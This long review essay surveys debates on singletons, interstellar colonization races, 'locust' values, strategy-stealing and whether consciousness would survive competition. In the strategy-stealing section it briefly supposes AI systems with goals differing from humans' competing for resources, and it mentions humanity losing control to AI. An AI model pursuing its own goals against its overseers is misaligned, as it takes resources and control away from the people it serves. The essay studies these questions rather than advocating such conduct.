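A singleton that settled other stars would have to enforce its laws across distances that messages take years to cross. Bostrom considered this a technical problem. The singleton could give every colonizer a basic desire to obey its laws, one of which would require colonizers to give their offspring the same desire. The laws would also require stricter checks as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. The singleton could postpone settling widely until the checks were good enough.

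As the singleton founds more colonies, each colony's chance of defecting must not only approach zero but fall considerably faster than the number of colonies rises. If the singleton founds a hundred times as many colonies per century as it once did, and each is a hundredth as likely to defect, the expected number of defections per century stays the same, and one will eventually happen.

Hanson calls this the single failure problem. In his blog post *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he argues that one lasting failure, by descendants who expand without limit, can cancel all the successes. He expects that within a few centuries a strong world government will manage economic competition, overpopulation and drifting values. Independent colonies could undo this, and would also lower the status of the people in charge. Distant colonists can't wait for central approval or take part in government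 as equals without slowing everything down. Hanson therefore predicts that the authorities will be strongly tempted to ban interstellar colonization beyond some manageable limit, and that the great ideological conflict of the future will be between them and rebels who want to leave.

He suggested that if aliens explain some UFO sightings, they probably come from a civilization that has enforced such a ban for millions of years, and are here to impose it on humans. His forecast about humans does not depend on this suggestion.

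Such a ban would put a civilization at a great disadvantage if it met an expanding one. It would also defeat much of Bostrom's purpose. He wanted a singleton partly to keep competitors from wasting the resources of space in a race, and a civilization that stayed near its home star would hardly use those resources.

*What to Do in a Vulnerable Universe*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a looser arrangement that caps the resources any civilization may own and allows one enforcer enough to crush anyone who exceeds the cap. Such an enforcer would be a minimal singleton within its reach. The essay acknowledges that the enforcer would have to spread its forces widely enough to respond quickly but keep them concentrated enough to win, and that civilizations might pool their resources to get around the cap.

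Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, gives a separate reason to want galaxy-wide government. If physics allows a weapon that could destroy a galaxy, and many independent star systems could each build one, one of them almost certainly will eventually.

### Permanent oppression and slow decay

Bostrom conceded that a singleton could make some dangers worse, especially the danger of a global and permanent oppressive regime. In *What is a Singleton?* he wrote that when an ordinary state goes bad, its rivals may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, foreign inventions may reach it, and better-run neighbours may give reformers a model. None of these checks would help the subjects of a bad singleton, which might also have the surveillance and mind-control technology to last forever. He suggested that a good singleton could reduce the danger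 by keeping a variety of societies within it, but a bad one would have no reason to.

Bostrom treated the question of what to promote now as separate from his main argument. Someone could accept that only a singleton can prevent the loss of consciousness and still oppose every attempt to build one, if those attempts were more likely to produce a tyranny.

Hanson (2021) raised a different worry in *Will World Government Rot?*, which asks whether a world government would improve or decay with age. He observed that competitive industries and whole biospheres keep innovating, while organisms, large pieces of software, legal codes and empires tend to become rigid and get replaced, and older firms grow more slowly than young ones. He did not claim to know which group a world government would belong to. His examples of decay give some cause for concern because in each case something new from outside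 could take over, whereas a world government would have nothing outside it that could replace it.

Robin Hanson fears a highly competent world government. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he considered his own proposal, "futarchy", in which voters choose measurable goals and betting markets choose the policies. He thinks existing forms of government are too incompetent to run a world for long. But a world futarchy whose goal was to preserve itself and please its residents might suppress every rival and let humanity dwindle comfortably to extinction.

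### Hanson against controlling descendants

Hanson's (2012) deeper objection is to the control itself. In a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, he discussed the proposal that all AI developers should give their systems approved values, or that the first to succeed should stop the others. He doubted that this was feasible and was wary of the power it would require. He wrote that people teach values to their children but are revolted by brainwashing that leaves a child unable to question those values. He called the approach "value totalitarianism", though he admitted that it belongs among the options.

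*AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) argues that people fear advanced AI because they evolved to fear strange and powerful competitors. It holds that fighting AI systems for being strange is a mistake in evolutionary terms, since they are humanity's descendants. This may explain some of the fear, but it doesn't answer Bostrom, who objects to descendants without conscious experience, however familiar or strange they are. Bostrom's example of the plague applies here too, because evolutionary success does not show that an outcome is good.

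Hanson also doubts that a government could escape selection. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he predicted that with enough further evolution, descendants will simply and consciously value having more descendants. He argued that if a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who gain influence over it, and under an autocrat it will favour those who win the autocrat's approval.

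A serious difficulty for the policy of taxes and subsidies is that officials would have to decide which minds are eudaemonic without being able to observe consciousness directly. Selection would then favour whichever agents could pass the official test with the fewest resources, including unconscious ones that had learned to imitate the right signs. The policy needs a test that is hard to pass without having the qualities it is meant to protect, and Bostrom did not describe one.

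Hanson could see no way out except to stop evolution or slow it to a crawl. That would require a strong government over the whole civilization, would work only until the civilization met aliens, and would risk decay, so he didn't think it was worth doing. A few hours later he added a qualification that comes close to Bostrom's second option. He wrote that there may be several stable outcomes, including one in which the most successful reproducers also happen to serve other values, but he doubted that anyone could maintain the right conditions for long.

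### Assadi's three ways to avoid an unchosen future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined whether anything less than a world government could steer evolution. Assadi defined an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone partly dissatisfied, as well as deliberately created markets and elections.

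The paper's main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so their numbers grew and they won fights over territory. But early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. The biologist Jared Diamond called the switch to farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replied that it wasn't really a mistake, since no one had been in a position to choose.

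Modern countries don't seem to live under this kind of pressure. Many restrict nuclear power, for example, although Assadi thinks they could compete better if they didn't. The paper's explanation is that technology now changes too quickly for selection to spread the practices best suited to any one stage of it. If technology eventually stops improving, selection will have enough time to spread them.

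Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could forbid practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. It might form by agreement or by conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar leap could take a country that has 15% today to 95%.
- Strong coordination among independent powers could do the same without a central authority. The fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves, since anyone who cheated was in somebody else's place.
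- A strong advantage for defenders would let each group ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life while the ocean kept farmers out.

Great powers find it harder to coordinate than fishers do, because states can hide their strength and break their promises. In future they might deposit large sums that they would lose if they cheated, or jointly build robots to enforce their treaties. Assadi is cautious about the robots. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write code for inspecting dismantled nuclear weapons that looked honest to expert readers but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program would have let a country keep more warheads than it had declared. Assadi is also unconvinced that advanced AI systems will coordinate easily by reading each other's code, since neural networks may be about as opaque to them as brains are to people.

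If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three conditions, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

Assadi puts no numbers into the formula. If each condition had a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had failed, the result would be 12.5%. A 20% chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first would lower this to 10%. Without that adjustment, getting below 1% would require giving each condition a chance of almost 80%. This supports Assadi's conclusion that only someone with very confident beliefs about the future can dismiss the possibility.

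Both world government and strong coordination, if they lasted, would count as singletons under Bostrom's broad definition. Defence is the real exception, because behind secure borders the taxed power in the example could fall to 7.6% of world wealth without losing anything it owned. It would still lose the competition for unclaimed resources, unless it could secure a large territory early. Assadi mentions that in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, which would give their owners perfect security. However, competition may determine who owns them before then.

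Another essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Choice Transition*, describes a lighter form of control, in which a far-sighted group would need only to influence which new forces emerge and how they behave. This would be less intrusive than most governments, but it would still have to reach everywhere, because a rival that developed outside the group's influence could outgrow the group.

Assadi is not enthusiastic about world government, and quotes Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might make it more stable. Assadi suggests that promoting coordination among states may be better. But Assadi also points out that those most worried about an evolutionary future tend to believe that competition shapes history more than decisions do, which is a reason to doubt that their own decisions, including any such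 effort, will make much difference.

The formula gives a lower bound only if competition is certain to decide the future when all three conditions fail. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi said he could see no way to avoid that outcome in that case. But it would be avoidable if agents who care about consciousness and leisure could compete as hard as anyone else and postpone enjoying their gains until the competition ended.

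## Whether colonists who want more than speed can keep up, 2008 to 2026

Colonists can compete first and enjoy themselves later only if those who care only about speed have little advantage over them. In Hanson's 1998 model, a lineage that diverts any resources from the race eventually loses its place at the front. He revisited the model in 2008 and concluded that the territory behind the front would be much livelier than he had thought.

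### A frontier in the year million

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson outlined how some of humanity's descendants might live a million years from now. "Hardscrapple" means tough and without luxuries. He argued that the distant future may be easier to describe than the next century. Nobody can foresee the inventions that even a few more doublings of the economy will bring, but after a million years technology should have reached known limits, such as the speed of light.

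Most of the assumptions come from the 1998 paper. He added that neighbouring oases gain little from developing their resources jointly, and that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage. He also assumed that even a moderately developed oasis can fight off invading seeds using far fewer resources than it takes to send them. Long-range weapons might still destroy an oasis, but the attacker would not get its resources.

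Hanson thought a central authority could control colonization only for a limited time. While the economy near Earth is growing and innovating quickly, the authority can send richer and more advanced expeditions to overrun anyone who left without permission. Once growth slows, the authority can no longer catch colonists who left early and travel fast.

He expected life at the front to be as hard as it is for most wild animals and was for most people in history, who lived at subsistence. He thought the colonists could still find value, nobility and happiness in it.

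A very intense race might also select for cooperation. Hanson described "threads", regions of space that are each the path of one group of colonists and their descendants out to the front. Members of a thread keep outsiders away and agree on who goes where, so no two of their seeds aim for the same oasis. They lose seeds to crowding only at the thread's surface. If a thread is ten oases wide and ten deep, 36% of the oases in each layer are on the border. If it is a hundred by a hundred, only 4% are. Big threads would therefore waste less than small ones, but a thread that used what it saved for comfort would still lose ground to one that used it for speed.

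Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants. Multiplying these figures gives a minimum expected share of 0.25%, which he considered very good for a forecast so far ahead. He said he was neither praising this future nor warning against it, and that its appeal to him would depend on the realistic alternatives.

### Colonists who stay put

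In 1998 Hanson expected the wave to leave a quiet, burnt region behind it. He then accepted on the mailing list that later arrivals would eventually fill the region, and in the 2008 chapter he gave a reason to expect the first wave itself to do so. Colonists at the front can occasionally leave a few members behind almost without slowing down. Hanson thought this likely, and wrote that those left behind would turn the region "from dead and empty to lively and full".

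It would be enough for colonists to remain at very few stars. If stars are 5 light-years apart and only one in a million still has colonists, the inhabited stars are about 500 light-years apart. Settlers spreading at 1% of the speed of light would cross that gap in 50,000 years.

Since the first colonists at an oasis can hold it indefinitely, the makeup of the region behind the front depends mainly on who chose to stay. If two types share the front equally, and one leaves settlers at one oasis in a thousand while the other does so at one in a million, the first type would own about 99.9% of that region. If each settlement used 1% of a colony's resources, settling at one oasis in a thousand would reduce the average colony's successors by only one part in 100,000. With one generation every 472 years, as in the earlier example, the first type would still make up 49.5% of the front after a million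 years.

Selection at the colonization front only weakly disfavors leaving settlers behind, and it doesn't determine what those settlers are like. Hanson concluded that their way of life could be somewhat arbitrary, though selection among them might eventually shape it. This forecast is less bleak than the one from 1998 because settlers who had stopped racing would hold most of the colonized territory, but they would have to live on whatever resources the racers had left.

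### Racing first and enjoying the gains later

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman argued on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, that colonists with good values would lose almost nothing to their rivals. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start to colonize an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman expected the two to spread at nearly equal speed, because the Eudaimonians could expand almost as fast as possible until they reached the farthest accessible galaxies, and only then spend resources on happiness.

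Until then, their probes would only need to carry an instruction to create good lives at the end. Any colonizing probe needs an AI system, star maps and a great deal of engineering knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The instruction might add one part in a billion to this. Engines, shielding and factories could weigh far more than the memory, so Shulman thought the instruction might slow travel by only one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, or less than four light-days. He expected random events such as meteorite impacts to matter far more.

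Hanson suggested in 1998 that small seeds might lose "a memory of human desires". Shulman's figure is a first guess at how much colonists would have to give up to keep that memory.

In an endless universe, even this penalty would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians and take everything beyond them. But space is expanding, and only galaxies within a few billion light-years are reachable. If the two civilizations start ten light-years apart, the Eudaimonians have a ten-light-year lead in the direction away from the Locusts. If they postponed their spending until the end, they would be slower by only one part in a trillion and would stay ahead for ten trillion light-years, much farther than either civilization could travel. The colonists in the earlier example, who diverted 10% of their resources along the way and were 0.6% slower, would lose the same lead after about 1,700 light-years.

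The Eudaimonians would also have to join in some of the waste. If dismantling a star system helped distant probes travel faster, they would do it early in the race, because they would gain more territory than they used up. As the universe filled up, dismantling a system would help fewer and fewer future colonies, so they could cut back well before the end and would have no reason to dismantle the last systems they reached.

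In the first comment under the post, Hanson agreed that colonists who controlled much of the front at the start could end up with much of whatever remained unburnt, provided they competed as aggressively as everyone else and used an oasis for other purposes only once it was too far behind the front to help. He added that this required "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

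Another commenter worried that mutant probes might drop the instruction and that the probes might suffer, for instance if running out of energy felt like starving. Shulman expected error-correcting codes to make harmful mutations extremely rare. He also thought propulsion, fuel and shielding would leave probes little room for minds, so their experiences would matter little compared with those of the societies they founded. The commenter came to think the original worry was at least somewhat too pessimistic.

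### Long jumps and few generations

A small handicap becomes a large one only over many generations. At 100 light-years per hop, as in the earlier example, a wave needs 500 hops to travel 50,000 light-years. If one type of colonist leaves 0.9 successors per hop and its rivals leave one, its numbers fall to 81% of their starting level after two hops and to about one part in 10^23 after 500.

Colonists may need only two hops, one to a galaxy and one to a star within it. In *Space races* (2018), Anders Sandberg built on an earlier calculation that a civilization could use a small part of one solar system to send probes to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would then build others for the stars around it. Stopping more often can extend the range, because the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe. A probe launched at half the speed of light gets 86% farther if it stops every billion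 years to accelerate again. Even with ten such stops, the handicapped type would keep about 35% of its numbers.

But long jumps bring another danger, because when two groups send probes straight to the same galaxy, the first to arrive takes it, however small its lead. Sandberg concluded that if each group can see what the other is doing, the richer one wins every destination it wants, since it can send the same probes slightly faster. Colonists who spent part of their wealth on good lives before launch could therefore lose every destination to a richer rival.

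Colonists who have fallen behind might recover by collecting more resources before the long flight. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources reaches a star 200 light-years away in 240 years. Its poorer rival would need 361 years, but can arrive in 214 if it first gathers resources from nearby stars. To win, it must spend between 7 and 40 years gathering them. The richer group could do the same, so the poorer one succeeds only if its rival makes a mistake.

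### Copying a rival's strategy

Shulman's Eudaimonians copy the Locusts' behaviour and differ only in what they do at the end. Seven years later, *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gave the general idea its usual name. The term comes from mathematical proofs that a player in a game can't have a winning strategy, because if one existed, the opponent could use it first.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered a world in which humans control 99% of resources and AI systems with other goals control 1%. He cited an argument by Jessica Taylor that humans could hope to keep 99% of the universe. If they divide into 99 groups, and each gains influence as effectively as the AI systems do, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI systems. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI systems could use, a similarly sized group of humans has a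 comparable one that wins about as much "flexible influence", which they can later use for whatever they want.

Impatience weakens the argument only a little if the humans act on it once. If they consumed half their resources at the start and the AI systems consumed none, the human share of what remained would fall from 99% to 98%. If the humans consumed a larger fraction of their resources than the AI systems did every year, their share would keep falling, as it did for the settlers who grew at 4% a year.

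Wei Dai, who had debated colonization with Hanson two decades earlier, objected in the comments that strategy-stealing was a goal to work towards. He argued that people might not understand a rival's subtler strategies well enough to copy them, and that an AI assistant that deferred to its owner's mistakes would compete badly. Christiano replied that he had meant strategy-stealing as an assumption for the sake of argument. He shared some of the concern, and added that people might hand their resources to an AI system with other goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

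### Wasteful races and locusts

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that he thought people often confuse. In the first, competition leaves everybody worse off than they could have been. Two countries in an arms race, for example, would both prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things. In the second, good values lose because the people who hold them can't or won't do what the winners do.

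Agreements can in principle solve the first problem. Two colonizers who want resources for some later purpose, even one as pointless as making paperclips, would be glad to stop burning galaxies for a slight gain in speed. Carlsmith was optimistic that better technology would make such agreements easier to keep.

A locust, in Carlsmith's sense, is an agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Burning a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster would be a terrible choice for anyone with plans for the galaxy, but a locust would lose nothing it cares about. Nobody can offer it anything in return for holding back. Carlsmith listed other reasons why copying a locust's strategy might fail. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, have fragile human bodies to protect, or lose time by thinking before they act.

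He acknowledged that locusts are a slightly unfair example, because he had searched all possible values for the ones that would cause the most trouble. Real competitors might never include a pure locust. But he saw a steady pressure toward locust-like values, since agents that come to value growth for its own sake may gain an advantage over those that value it as a means.

Carlsmith complained that Alexander's classic essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) doesn't distinguish the two problems adequately. Alexander used Moloch, an ancient god, as a symbol of competition that makes people sacrifice what they value. He described "multipolar traps", in which some competitors gain an edge by giving up something else they value, and the rest have to follow. He hoped for a "Gardener", a power that would optimize for human values, much like Bostrom's singleton.

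The essay's examples support the complaint. A reader's summary, *Notes on Moloch (ancient god of child sacrifice)*, lists ten, including arms races, a story about fish farmers who share a lake, countries that cut taxes to attract business, and cancer. Countries can sign a treaty on taxes because all of them want the revenue, but cancer cells cannot make agreements. Alexander's Gardener might deal with both problems, so the distinction may have mattered little to the essay's argument, but it matters to anyone who hopes that treaties will be enough.

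Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require people to keep locusts from arising or growing powerful. He found this frightening because of the control it would take.

A commenter on the talk was less worried, putting the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at about 80% and so estimating that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. This estimate assumes that locusts take everything if attackers have the advantage and nothing if defenders do. The second assumption is doubtful, because locusts could still win the race for unclaimed territory.

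### Dai's games

In a 2026 online discussion, Dai argued that strategy-stealing can fail even between agents who care only about outcomes. In one game, A and B compete for a prize that at most one of them can win. Each assigns a value of 3 to its own victory and 0 to a disaster in which both lose. A assigns 2 to B's victory, while B assigns 0 to A's.

A and B each value winning at 3 and disaster at 0. A values a win by B at 2, while B values a win by A at 0. A moves first and may surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of disaster. If A passes, B gets the same choice. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. B would press, because it can expect 1.8 from pressing and only 1.5 from passing. A can expect 1.8 from pressing, 1.2 from passing (because B would then press), and 2 from surrendering. A therefore surrenders immediately, and no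 one presses the button. B wins because it is willing to risk a disaster that A wants to avoid, and A cannot copy this without changing what it cares about.

Dai thought colonization had the same structure, because a reckless side could threaten to burn resources that the other side wanted to keep. Another participant replied that colonists could send enormous numbers of probes at nearly maximum speed using a tiny fraction of their resources, so burning more would gain them little. Dai conceded that a little extra speed might not help much but argued that a colonizer could still gain by sending more ships.

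Dai used a second game to show how this could work. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for another of equal size. Each decides how much of its half to burn, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion to what they burned. If A burns cA and B burns cB, A ends up with

U = (0.5 − cA) + cA/(cA + cB).

A gains by burning more as long as each extra unit burned wins more than one unit of the new galaxy. It stops gaining when cB/(cA + cB)² = 1. A and B are in the same position, so each burns 0.25, or half its holdings. They split the new galaxy equally and end with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to burn almost nothing, each would have ended with nearly 1.

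The formula in Dai's game also covers a locust that burns its entire 0.5, though the game doesn't include one. The rival's best reply is to burn about 0.21. The locust then takes 71% of the new galaxy, and the rival ends with 0.59, with 0.29 from each galaxy. The rival could instead match the locust and take half of the new galaxy. It would then own only 0.5 in total at first, but would be better placed in any contest for a third galaxy.

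These losses depend on the assumption that the new territory is only as large as the old. If the new territory were a hundred galaxies, a locust's rival would do best to burn everything as well. The rival would then win fifty galaxies, and the two sides together would have burned less than 1% of all the resources in the game. A single launch towards every reachable galaxy is closer to this case. Short hops are closer to Dai's version, because once a spherical wave has advanced by 100 hops, each new layer is only 2% larger than the last, and colonists gain little by burning one layer to win the next.

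A third participant had once thought Hanson was probably right but, after recently looking into the question, put the chance that uncoordinated settlement would squander most of the Galaxy at about 30%. The participant noted that Hanson's papers never estimate how much a race would destroy and are consistent with a loss of less than a millionth. For instance, colonists might use most of the starlight emitted during the race, but that is a tiny fraction of all the light the stars will ever emit.

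### The physics that would decide the matter

The price of speed is easiest to calculate. *Space races* gives formulas for the energy needed to accelerate a probe and for the fuel it must carry to stop. With perfect engines, which turn all their fuel into light, they give these figures for a flight of 100,000 light-years:

| Speed | Launch energy compared with 0.99c | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 0.07 | 111,100 years |
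| 0.99c | 1 | 101,000 years |
| 0.999c | 11 | 100,100 years |
| 0.9999c | 115 | 100,010 years |

Each additional nine in a probe's speed requires at least ten times as much energy as the last and saves about a tenth as many years. This alone wouldn't stop a race, because a probe that arrives 90 years early still takes the galaxy. Dust might stop it, because a single grain can destroy a probe at such speeds. Once both sides have reached the highest speed that probes can survive, neither can gain a further advantage.

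Sandberg calculated that accelerating probes to even very high speeds would take few resources compared with the space they could reach. One solar system's mass could launch 540 billion tonnes of probes towards each of 10^15 stars at about 96% of the speed of light. He still thought a race could do harm, because large numbers of probes could consume any amount of material, and groups that could go no faster might launch more of them, each for a small extra chance of winning. Whether extra probes raise that chance as steadily as in Dai's game therefore matters more than how fast they can go.

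*Relativistic Colonization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a kind of probe that could make the race far more destructive. These probes would gather matter and multiply during the flight, so that they reach a whole galaxy at once instead of spreading from a single star. To bring the gathered matter up to their own speed, they would have to push other matter backwards. The essay concludes that competing probes might burn most of the reachable universe as rocket fuel. A commenter replied that stopping or swerving to collect fuel would lose more time than it gained, and that a probe flying straight at 0.99c would beat one that reached 0.999c after several stops. Nobody in the discussion calculated which design would win.

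Colonists who arrive first must also be able to keep what they take. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), a blog post whose author admits to not being a physicist, argues that they can. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that an invader must carry fuel to brake at its destination and use more energy to accelerate that fuel. By the formula in *Space races*, a ship with a fusion engine would need a launch mass of about 64,000 tonnes for every tonne it brought to a halt from 87% of the speed of light.

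Lasers don't need to brake, and their targets get no warning. But 80,000 Hours points out that someone firing at the Milky Way from the Andromeda galaxy sees targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit a star, whose path is predictable, but would miss any habitat that had changed course even slightly. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an anonymous critique of the 2025 post, objects that laser beams also spread out, which makes an attack even harder. A beam of infrared light from a mirror one kilometre wide would be several times as wide as Neptune's orbit when it arrived.

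The advantage is weaker within a galaxy, because an attacker's information about a star 100 light-years away is only 200 years out of date when the beam arrives. Another commenter on Carlsmith's talk noted that the most efficient structures may be too large to dodge a beam, so colonists might have to choose between using their resources efficiently and keeping them safe.

Sandberg relied on a different protection. Owners could threaten to destroy their resources before an invader got them, leaving the invader with a loss. This threat works on someone who wants the resources for later, but it might not deter a rival who wants to deny them to everyone else.

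No defence would help if a small group could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The commenter who gave defenders an 80% chance thought there was around a 40% chance that this is possible, but excluded it from the 80% estimate because vacuum decay would win nobody any resources.

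Finally, good colonists may have to hold their territory for a very long time. The universe is cooling, and colder computers need less energy for each calculation, so colonists who wait can compute more. Sandberg cited an estimate that using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30. Shulman accepted that the need for defence might spoil plans that took trillions of years, but noted that colonists could at least use their resources quickly. By the estimate Sandberg cited, doing so could lose them almost all of that value.

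## Whether consciousness and leisure would survive competition, 2014 to 2026

The forecasts are based on the premise that competitors could save resources by doing without consciousness and leisure. If either trait helps its owner compete, selection will keep it without a singleton's protection. In 2004 Bostrom described what would follow if the premise were true, but did not try to show that it is. Later writers have examined it more closely.

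### Bostrom's restatement in *Superintelligence*

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom moved both scenarios into a chapter on "multipolar" outcomes, in which many powers have advanced machine intelligence and none dominates. He kept much of the wording but gave AI a larger part. He thought an unconscious workforce was most plausible if it consisted of AIs, which engineers might build very differently from human minds. Even if uploads came first, competition could gradually replace them with software that was less and less like a brain.

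He also considered the loss of pleasure and pain, which brains use to steer behaviour. An artificial agent might instead store an explicit description of its goals and calculate which action best serves them, without having any state that corresponds to enjoying or disliking its work.

The largest addition concerns the mood of uploads who work all the time. A blog later reprinted the passage as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017). Owners could adjust an upload's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs, so its happiness would depend on which mood was most productive, whatever its surroundings. People today report being fairly happy, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but Bostrom warned that a mood that suited hunter-gatherers might not suit modified uploads. Cheerfulness may have spread because it made people popular. In that case people are more cheerful than their work requires,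 and an owner interested only in output would make uploads less cheerful. Bostrom claimed only that nobody knows which mood would be most productive. If it were joyful eagerness, the uploads' lives could be wonderful, but if it were an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes, they might wish they had never been born.

In 2004 Bostrom had called the workers' world impoverished without suggesting that they would suffer, so this possibility is darker. The book is milder in other ways. He allowed that a future of drudgery might seem abhorrent, worthless or merely impoverished, depending on one's values. He recommended making sure that somebody could intervene if things went wrong, and he discussed how a singleton might still form later, by treaty or through a technological breakthrough.

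Scott Alexander went further than Bostrom in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (July 2014). He was fairly sure that fierce competition among minds that can edit themselves would strip away love, family, art and hobbies. He saw a faint hope that transactions across the whole economy might form patterns that copy themselves and evolve, and that some of those patterns might eventually think. He described the second half of the post as crackpottery.

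### Four ways consciousness could relate to useful work

Difficult work might require consciousness. According to global workspace theory, people are conscious of whatever information is in a shared store of limited capacity. Specialized parts of the brain compete to put information into the store, which broadcasts it to the rest. Higher-order theories hold that a conscious mind must monitor its own states. Sharing information in this way and monitoring one's own states could both help a planner or a scientist. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) notes that researchers often regard consciousness as an adaptation that improves decisions, perception and memory.

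If every capable mind needs a workspace, and having one is enough to be conscious, then selecting for ability also selects for consciousness, and Bostrom's uninhabited society could not arise. But someone can accept workspace theory and still doubt that a workspace is the only good way to organize a mind. In the outsourcing scenario, modules that trade with one another might work without a shared workspace.

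Consciousness might instead be a by-product that has no effect on the work, like the noise of an engine. Selection would then not act on it directly, and it would last only as long as the processes that happen to produce it. Integrated information theory has a similar implication, because it ties consciousness to how a system's physical parts affect one another. Two computers could run the same program equally well but differ in how conscious they were, so whether consciousness survived might depend on which kind of chip was cheaper.

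A third possibility is that consciousness is one efficient design among several. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025) argue for something close to this in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*. They discuss "experiential awareness", meaning the ability to tell the present moment from remembered or imagined ones, and take no position on whether it involves feeling. Early animals reacted automatically to what they sensed. Mammals later evolved the ability to imagine possible futures, using some of the same circuits that process sight and sound. A mammal that imagined a predator could therefore set off its own fear response, so its brain had to keep track of what was real. Sritriratanarak and Garcia conclude that machines without such inherited reflexes could reach any level of intelligence without this awareness.

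The conclusion seems too strong. A robot that plans while it moves must also avoid confusing its predictions with its sensor readings. Engineers can label each, but the machine then distinguishes the present from the imagined, which is most of what the definition requires.

If conscious and unconscious designs were equally productive, chance and starting conditions would determine which prevailed. In the standard model of this kind of random drift, a type's chance of eventually taking over equals its current share of the population, so a conscious type that began with 90% would have a 90% chance. This would favour consciousness in an economy that began with uploads, assuming uploads are conscious, but perhaps not in one that began with AI.

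Finally, consciousness might be a net disadvantage. According to *Consciousness As Entropy Reduction (Short Version)* (2025), the mechanism behind it takes a lot of resources to run, develop and evolve. Brains do too, so this alone wouldn't eliminate consciousness. It becomes a handicap when a rival can get the same results without it. With enough growth, even a small handicap is decisive, as it was for the settlers who grew at 4% a year beside neighbours growing at 5%.

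The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested that superintelligent AI might not need consciousness because it might find everything easy. People concentrate on new or difficult tasks and do familiar ones automatically. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replied in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that such minds would have to compete with one another for resources, so life would not be easy for them. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing would be difficult, but it doesn't show that a machine would need consciousness to do difficult things. For example, two evenly matched chess programs give each other a hard game, and few people think either experiences it.

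In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) connects feeling with survival more than with intelligence. Living things must keep rebuilding themselves or die, and selection has given them internal guides that change their behavior before a threat kills them. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might poison it. Language models produce text for people and do not need to maintain themselves, so Heylighen concludes that they cannot feel or suffer.

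This reasoning could reverse Bostrom's worry. Machines that had to find energy, repair themselves and avoid destruction would be more like animals than a chatbot is, so competition might give rise to feeling that wasn't there before. But software with thousands of backups would be much less vulnerable than an animal, and might never meet the condition for feeling.

### Carlsmith on the limit of competition

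Joe Carlsmith, whose talk on locusts came out in July 2025, returned to the subject that November in *Consciousness and Competition*, a Forethought podcast interview. According to Forethought, he works at Anthropic on the character of its AI model Claude.

Carlsmith argued that power wins competitions, and that power is not the same as goodness. He compared joy, love, beauty and consciousness to holidays at a company that gives workers only as many as productivity requires. Once the company can build digital workers that need no holidays, it gives none. He also argued that even if goodness and power usually go together, selecting hard enough for power will tend to produce winners that are ordinary or worse in other respects, just as the tallest person alive is probably not the best basketball player, even though height helps.

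The holiday comparison works better for leisure than for consciousness, because a company can see what a day off costs, but whether it could save anything by removing consciousness depends on which of the four relations holds.

Carlsmith thinks digital minds could be conscious. He imagines someone who discovers that their brain is a computer made of gold, and asks whether a silver computer running the same algorithm would be conscious too. The silver computer would behave identically and report its experiences by the same process, which doesn't depend on the computer being gold. He finds this convincing, though he thinks extending the argument from gold computers to real neurons is harder than many people assume. The argument gives little reason to expect consciousness to survive in a competitive economy, because competition would change the algorithm as well as the material.

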